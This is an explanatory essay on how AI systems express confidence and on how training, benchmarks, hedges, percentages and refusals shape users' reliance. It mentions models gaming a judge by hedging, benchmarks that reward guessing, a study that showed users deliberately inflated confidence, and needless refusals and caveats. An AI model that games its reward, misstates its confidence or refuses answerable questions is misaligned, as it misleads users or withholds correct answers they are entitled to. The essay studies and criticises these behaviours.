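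Leng and colleagues found that two AI systems gave mostly high confidence scores after training on preferences, whereas earlier versions had used more of the scale. The results of their main experiment were less clear. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, on six sets of questions, each asked in two ways. Ordinary RLHF lowered the error for the Llama 3 system in 9 of 12 comparisons, but results for Mistral were mixed.

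One reason is that the training also made Llama 3 more accurate. On school mathematics problems that it solved step by step, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.26. If all of that error was overconfidence, the model's confidence was about 98% before RLHF and nearly 100% afterwards, so the error fell because more of its answers were correct.

Overconfidence may also have sources other than human ratings. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that training after the initial stage still damages calibration, partly because developers don't measure calibration. It cites evidence that AI systems trained to follow instructions are more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own than when it is presented as a user's.

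Hosking and colleagues also found that answers from Meta's Llama 2 were more assertive than answers of the same rated quality from Cohere's Command. Both companies had used human preferences in training, though in different ways, so systems that learn from human ratings can still differ in how assertive they are.

### Does better calibration make an AI less popular?

The clearest evidence that rewards affect confidence comes from changing the rewards. Leng and colleagues retrained the reward model to favour high confidence on better answers and low confidence on worse ones. In a separate method, they adjusted the score directly. An answer one point above the recent average gained 0.8 points if the system claimed 90% confidence and lost 0.8 if it claimed 10%. For an answer one point below average, these adjustments were reversed.

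Both methods improved calibration. On one set of common-sense questions, Llama 3's calibration error was 0.17 after ordinary RLHF, 0.12 with the retrained reward model and 0.05 with the adjusted scores. But the adjustment's bonus grows linearly with stated confidence, so a system scores highest by claiming either 0% or 100%, whereas Brier's rule encourages honest figures in between.

The changes had little effect on two tests of general helpfulness. On MT-Bench, Llama 3 scored 8.00 after ordinary RLHF and 8.05 and 7.87 with the two methods. On Arena-Hard, it scored 14.6, 14.1 and 13.7, in the same order. Mistral's scores also changed little. But both tests use an AI judge instead of users, and neither focuses on answers that express doubt. The results show that better calibration needn't make an AI system less helpful, but they don't show whether people would like it less.

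People sometimes reward well-expressed doubt. In the sports studies, participants rated advisers who gave odds above those who made definite predictions. In the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, people accepted fewer wrong moves when only those moves carried hedges. But this result measures reliance, and a rater who finds a hedge useful may still choose the answer without one.

Raters who compare single answers also can't see the later effects of misplaced confidence. In another experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable*, groups of 25 people played 50 rounds of a trivia game with feedback. For one group, the AI gave five confident errors in the first 20 rounds, and for another it gave five hesitant correct answers. On the remaining questions, its wording matched its accuracy. People who had seen the confident errors correctly decided whether to rely on it 86% of the time on those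 questions, compared with 98% for people who had seen the hesitant correct answers.

Training can also make a system hedge too much. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a way to train AI systems to write image captions, using a judge that compares individual claims. A system could game the judge by hedging throughout, so the developers allowed some hedges and reduced the reward by about 10% for each extra one. Five extra hedges cut it by 39%.

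### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Developers also want their systems to do well on standard tests, most of which reward guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues examined ten major tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

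Kalai and colleagues propose telling the AI system to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the threshold is 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. An answer with chance *p* of being right then has an expected score of *p* − 9(1 − *p*), while "I don't know" still scores zero.

| Chance of being right | Expected score with no penalty | Expected score with a 9-point penalty |
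| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.60 | −3.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.50 |

Developers can use the same idea in training. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong one, with a larger λ if mistakes are more harmful. A system then does best by answering only when its confidence is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% if λ is 1 and 99% if λ is 99.

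OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example of how much scoring matters. On a test of short factual questions, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. A newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The older model ranks higher if only right answers count. If each right answer added a point and each wrong answer subtracted one, the older model would score −51 per 100 questions and the newer one −4.

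A test that checks only whether an answer is correct discourages an AI system from declining to answer but not from hedging, because "I'm not sure, but I think it's the Montagues" earns the same point as "the Montagues". Raters' dislike of hedges is a separate pressure, but the two could reinforce each other, with tests encouraging systems to guess and ratings encouraging them to state those guesses confidently.

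### Do current AI systems overstate or understate their confidence?

Current systems can be overconfident or underconfident, depending on the system and the task. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested in June 2026 were overconfident, by up to 29 points. The models in its July group were much better calibrated, and several were slightly underconfident.

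Two more papers compare stated confidence with accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested AI agents on factual questions, and *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) asked models to identify the author of a text. The table shows average confidence minus accuracy in percentage points, so a positive figure means overconfidence.

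| Task | Model | Confidence minus accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting AI portraits | GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.1 |
| Spotting AI portraits | Claude Fable 5 | −5.7 |
| Factual questions (answers with 90–100% confidence) | GPT-5.6 Sol | +15.6 |
| Identifying authors | GPT-6.1 Sol | +3.0 |
| Identifying authors | Gemini 4 Argon | +7.5 |
| Identifying authors | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | about +38 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly calibrated on portraits but overconfident on factual questions, where it gave nearly every answer at least 90% confidence. Claude models understated their confidence when identifying authors. Claude Fable 5.2 named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in only 0.3% of its answers, compared with 5.1% for DeepSeek.

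Newer models aren't always better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports this for multiple-choice questions, although two of the models it tested had better Brier scores than its human tester. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), confidence either didn't predict correctness or was higher on wrong answers for five of six models.

An AI system's confidence estimates can also be useful for ranking its answers even if the percentages are off. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to estimate its chance of settling open mathematical conjectures and then had it try 87 of them. If you pick at random one conjecture it settled and one it didn't, there is about a 71% chance that it had given the settled one a higher estimate.

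These results come from asking models to state their confidence as a number, whereas raters mostly see ordinary answers. A model could give a reasonable percentage on request and still leave doubt out of its normal replies. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured how often models hedged without being asked to express uncertainty. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedging was a weak sign of error, since 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones.

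These figures imply that about 6% of all the answers were right but hedged, while about 33% were wrong and unhedged. However, only 2.1% of the wrong answers had an assertive tone, which fits the finding that raters don't favour emphatic wording.

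## How should an AI express doubt about an answer that is probably right?

If an AI can only sound sure or unsure, an answer with an 80% chance of being right should sound sure when mistakes are cheap and unsure when they are expensive. Suppose that users follow every answer that sounds sure and ignore every answer that sounds unsure. Following a wrong answer costs them *L*, and ignoring a right one costs them *M*. If the answer has a chance *q* of being right, sounding sure costs (1 − *q*)*L* on average and sounding unsure costs *qM*. Sounding sure is therefore better when

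*q* > *L* / (*L* + *M*)

The threshold is 50% if *L* and *M* are equal and 90% if *L* is nine times *M*. In a quiz they are about equal, so the AI should sound sure of an answer it thinks is 80% likely to be right. For a question about the dose of a medicine, 80% is probably not enough.

Users seem to recognise this difference. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 77% of respondents said it was important to know when a chatbot isn't confident about legal matters, but only 42% said so about role-playing and games.

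### Why degrees of confidence work better

An AI often doesn't know how much a mistake would harm the person asking. Suppose two people get the same answer, which has an 80% chance of being right. Ignoring it if it's right does each of them 1 unit of harm. Following it if it's wrong does the first person 1 unit of harm and the second person 9.

| How the AI presents the answer | Average cost to the first person | Average cost to the second person | Total |
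| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sure | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Unsure | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| "80%" | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

If the AI gives the percentage, the first person follows the answer and the second ignores it, which is the best choice for each. If the AI can only sound sure or unsure, it misleads one of them.

Degrees of confidence are even more useful when people can check the answer. Suppose checking reveals the truth but lowers the second person's payoff by 0.3. They should follow the answer without checking if its chance of being right is above about 97%, ignore it if the chance is below 30%, and check it if the chance is in between. "I'm not sure" could describe an answer with a 20% chance or one with an 80% chance, so they can't tell from it whether to check.

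This assumes people understand the stated confidence. Warren and colleagues point out that someone who reads "85% confident" as "already verified" will probably check too little.

### What readers infer from wording and length

Readers can tell little from ordinary AI explanations about which answers are doubtful. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read answers from three AI models and estimate the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with each model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers.

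Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, the models were more confident in the right one 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' usual explanations were more confident in the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, not much better than guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, people also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. They began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Some were long, some short, and some gave only the answer and the statement of confidence. People gave higher estimates with each step up in stated confidence, so they understood the wording.

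Participants also gave higher confidence estimates when the explanation was longer, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The chance that they had more confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one was 54% with long explanations and 57% with no explanation. A long explanation can therefore offset some of the doubt that a hedge conveys.

When Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were closer to the model's real accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation, because no participant used an AI that always matched its wording to its confidence. People might do better with such an AI once they learned to rely on its wording.

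Although participants' estimates improved when the wording matched the model's confidence, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate. Most of them knew too little about the subjects. When they rejected the AI's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions.

### Numbers or words

Phrases such as "very confident" are easy to read but vague. Warren and colleagues cite research in which people differed widely over what that phrase means. Most of the eight people they interviewed preferred percentages, which seemed more exact, though some found a percentage just as vague if nobody explained where it came from.

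In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, percentages produced the lowest initial trust of the six versions. A "high confidence" or "low confidence" label produced higher trust, but only by about an eighth of a standard deviation. The comparison combines right and wrong answers, so lower trust isn't necessarily worse.

Percentages seem better when the user has a decision to make, because they let people apply their own threshold for acting. The sports studies found that listeners don't usually rate advisers lower for giving odds. The AI also needs to explain what its number means. "I get about eight in ten questions like this right" is harder to misunderstand than "80% confidence", although Warren and colleagues didn't test this kind of wording.

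### Doubt about one claim or the whole answer

A single confidence score isn't very helpful for a long answer. If an answer makes ten separate claims and each has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. A score of 60% would be accurate, but on average 9.5 of the claims would be right, and the reader wouldn't know which ones to check.

*SpanUQ* (2026), which describes a method for estimating uncertainty about parts of an answer, warns that if only the doubtful claims are marked, readers may assume someone has checked the rest. Such methods often look for claims that change when the model answers the same question several times, so they are least likely to flag an error that the model repeats every time.

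*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of marking an answer with 208 participants in two experiments. In the first, IBM employees read an answer about Beyoncé's film roles next to a source text they could assume was correct. The researchers had written the answer so that about half of it was wrong, and they scored each part from 0 to 1 for how well it matched the source.

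Participants preferred the version that gave every phrase a background colour, on a scale from red for false to green for true. They found it easier to check than plain text and trusted the AI more. This is surprising because the answer was half wrong, but they may have been giving the system credit for marking its own mistakes. An earlier paper on this work, *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), reports that people who had thought the plain answer was accurate lost trust once they saw the errors marked.

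The scores in these experiments were reliable because the researchers assigned them by hand. A real system would sometimes colour an error green, which could be worse than leaving it unmarked.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) used a model's actual uncertainty and found less encouraging results. In the study, 400 people answered two hard reasoning questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. On the reasoning questions, the advice was right about half the time.

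Some participants saw the advice with uncertain words highlighted in red or pink. Others saw a fixed reminder to verify it, or advice that hinted at the answer without stating it. The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer on the reasoning questions after first choosing a different one.

| Version of the advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Difference |
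| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Fixed reminder | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Answer only implied | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Highlighting reduced the use of wrong advice by 18 points and of right advice by 14, though the second drop could be due to chance. If both figures are accurate and the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful, highlighting helps only if the AI is right in less than 56% of the cases where the user disagrees with it. If following a wrong answer is nine times as harmful as ignoring a right one, that threshold rises to about 92%.

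In the jar task, highlighting made people less willing to adopt good advice in full (30%, compared with 47% for plain advice). It also lowered their ratings of how accurate and helpful the advice was.

One likely reason is that Bo and colleagues highlighted words that the model had given a low probability. A low probability can reflect a choice between synonyms, such as "film" and "movie", rather than uncertainty about the fact. Participants knew that the colours meant uncertainty, but nobody told them how the researchers had measured it.

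The fixed reminder did surprisingly well, given that it was the same on every answer and so couldn't show which ones were wrong. Bo and colleagues suggest it added just enough effort to stop people from accepting advice out of habit. But the result comes from two questions, and in the jar task the reminder didn't significantly improve people's ability to tell good advice from bad.

### Hiding the doubtful part

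An AI can also leave out whatever is doubtful. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) tested ways of hiding or highlighting doubtful content on 148 participants. In one AI answer, a man "studied architecture before moving to Paris in 1950". Some participants saw the doubtful part highlighted, some saw a gap in its place, and some saw a vaguer version in which he moved "to another country in the 1950s".

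People trusted the AI more when it removed the doubtful details or made them vague than when it highlighted them, and they thought the answers were just as good. But human fact-checkers had already identified the false details, so hiding them always made the answer more accurate. An AI that hides every detail it is only 80% sure of would hide four true details for each false one.

A vague answer such as "He moved abroad in the 1950s" can, like an adviser's range, be right even when the best guess is wrong, but it leaves out the best guess. "He moved abroad in the 1950s, probably to Paris in 1950" would give the reader both.

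### Reasons and sources

People want to know why an AI is unsure. Warren and colleagues' interviewees often asked what a confidence score was based on, and one suggested marking the parts of an answer that needed checking.

A reason for doubt is most useful when it tells people what to check. "Two guidelines give different starting doses" is more useful than "I may be wrong" because readers can check the guidelines. The reason also has to be the real one. In one version of the experiment by Warren and colleagues, the chatbot calculated the acceleration of a block and then warned of possible "disagreement in the math world". The answer was wrong because the chatbot multiplied where it should have divided, and nobody disputes the formula. A reader who believed the warning would have looked for a controversy instead of checking the arithmetic.

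Sources let people judge an answer without relying on the AI's confidence. Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, varied how certain an AI was about claims that people were fact-checking. Participants used the underlying evidence to check the AI both when it was certain and when it was unsure. They looked at the evidence less when the AI also gave a written explanation, but went back to it when the explanation seemed weak.

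In everyday use, sources are a less reliable safeguard. Some chatbot users interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* said they might not click a link if they were in a hurry, and one had followed links to websites that didn't exist. Having other information doesn't guarantee that people will catch errors either. In a small study in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants ended up agreeing with ChatGPT on 9 of the 13 questions it had first answered wrongly.

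A hedge may encourage people to open the sources. Sohn, Hong and Park report in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* that people checked the source for 70% of answers that began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of those that didn't. But they tested only six people, and some of their other figures look odd. Participants who didn't open the source apparently accepted every answer with an irrelevant source but only about 62% of those with a relevant one, although they couldn't have known which sources were relevant.

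### Refusing to answer

Refusing to answer is the most cautious option and the one people like least. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people an AI's responses to 18 general questions. Participants saw the AI refuse to answer none, two or four of the questions, and half of those who saw refusals also saw a brief reason, such as conflicting information. Half of the answers the AI gave were wrong.

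On a five-point scale, the results imply average satisfaction of about 3.8 for right answers, 3.0 for wrong ones and 1.4 for refusals. Participants rated the wrong answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the right ones, so they had some sense of the difference, but they still preferred a doubtful answer to none. Nahar and colleagues warn that training on such ratings could teach an AI to guess.

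When the AI refused twice, giving a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. When it refused four times, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be chance. People's overall opinion of the AI didn't differ significantly between the groups, so a few refusals don't seem to do much harm. But people who dislike uncertainty rated an AI that never refused 0.41 points higher than one that sometimes refused.

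Nahar and colleagues found no sign that refusing some questions makes an AI's other answers more credible, which would have been a reason to refuse. Participants rated the answers of an AI that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those of an AI that never did. However, they didn't learn which answers were right, so they couldn't tell whether the AI was refusing the questions it would have got wrong. It wasn't, because the researchers chose which questions it refused, and half of its remaining answers were wrong.

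Refusing to give an answer that is probably right usually deprives the user of a correct answer. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which one version of Llama 3.1 made the fewest errors when it answered but refused 57% of the questions it could have answered. A hedged answer at least gives the user something to check. Refusing makes more sense when users would follow the answer despite the hedge and a mistake would be very serious.

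### Should an AI err on the side of caution?

Warren and colleagues suggest that it may be better for a chatbot to state too little confidence than too much. They found that trust fell further after confident errors, and they argue that people consider it worse to follow bad advice than to miss good advice.

The argument for expressing doubt is weaker when an answer is probably right, because confident errors are then rare. In the experiments with human advisers, sounding sure improved a source's average rating if it was right more than about 70% of the time. By that measure, an AI that hedges answers with a 90% chance of being right would lower its credibility. People would also ignore some of its correct answers, as they did with the underconfident AI in the city photograph experiment.

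Unnecessary hedges also make the necessary ones less useful. Imagine an AI that gets 90 of 100 questions right:

| | Hedged and wrong | Hedged and right | Share of hedged answers that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selective AI | 8 | 7 | 53% |
| Cautious AI | 9 | 41 | 18% |

A user who checks every hedged answer finds an error in about half of them with the selective AI and in less than a fifth with the cautious one. Checking the cautious AI's 35 extra hedged answers finds only one more error. Those checks are worthwhile only if missing that error would be worse than doing 35 more checks, which is plausible for a drug dose but not for a quiz question.

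In practice, users may stop checking. Bo and colleagues raise this concern about their fixed reminder, citing research on alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that are usually unfounded. A user who ignores all the cautious AI's hedges would miss nine errors, including the eight that the selective AI would have helped them find.

This argument applies mainly to an AI that uses the same hedge for nearly everything. An AI that understates its confidence but still gives higher scores to better answers does less harm if users get enough feedback to learn what its scores mean, as they did in the dot game.

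An AI can avoid much of the dispute by separating how likely its answer is to be right from what the user should do about it. "This is very likely right, but check with a pharmacist before you take it" is cautious about the decision without understating the AI's confidence. But the advice has to depend on the question, or it becomes another fixed reminder. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, every answer about the blood pressure drug ended with advice to consult a healthcare professional, whether the dose was right or dangerously high.

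### Adjusting confidence to suit the user

Designers could also adjust the confidence an AI displays to correct for how people interpret it. If people treat "80%" as 70%, the AI could show a higher number when it is 80% confident.

In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022), Kailas Vodrahalli, Tobias Gerstenberg and James Zou tested whether adjusting the confidence an AI displays could improve people's final judgments. They used data from thousands of interactions to predict how people respond to AI advice, then adjusted the displayed confidence accordingly. Across four tasks, people did better when the AI appeared more confident than it was, even if its original confidence had been well calibrated.

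The obvious objection is that the displayed number is false. Someone who takes "90%" literally will rely too much on an answer with an 80% chance of being right, and users haven't agreed to let a designer secretly correct their judgment. If users learn from feedback what the scores really mean, the adjustment will also no longer suit them, and those who notice it may stop believing the scores altogether.

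Supporters could reply that communication is meant to give people accurate beliefs, and that if nearly everyone hears "80%" as 70%, the true figure also misleads them. This is a good argument for choosing words carefully, because a phrase like "fairly sure" means whatever readers take it to mean. Steyvers and colleagues did something similar in their simulation, looking for the levels of internal confidence at which each phrase worked best. But the meaning of a percentage doesn't depend on how readers take it, so the honest solution is to keep the figure and explain it better.

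### What developers ask of their models

In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic also asks Claude to be calibrated and open about how confident it is. That would rule out both inflated confidence scores and deliberate understatement. Anthropic treats needless caveats as a fault, so it doesn't regard hedging as automatically safe.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, ranked possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking puts a hedged right answer above a refusal, unlike a policy of refusing whenever in doubt. OpenAI revises the document regularly, so later versions may differ.

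When a model should hedge depends on how much better or worse each outcome is, not only on how the outcomes rank. Suppose a right answer scores 2 if confident and 1 if hedged, a wrong answer scores −2 if confident and −1 if hedged, and no answer scores 0. The model should then sound sure whenever its answer is more likely right than wrong and otherwise say nothing, so hedging is never the best choice. If a confident wrong answer scores −10 instead, hedging is best for answers with a 50% to 90% chance of being right.
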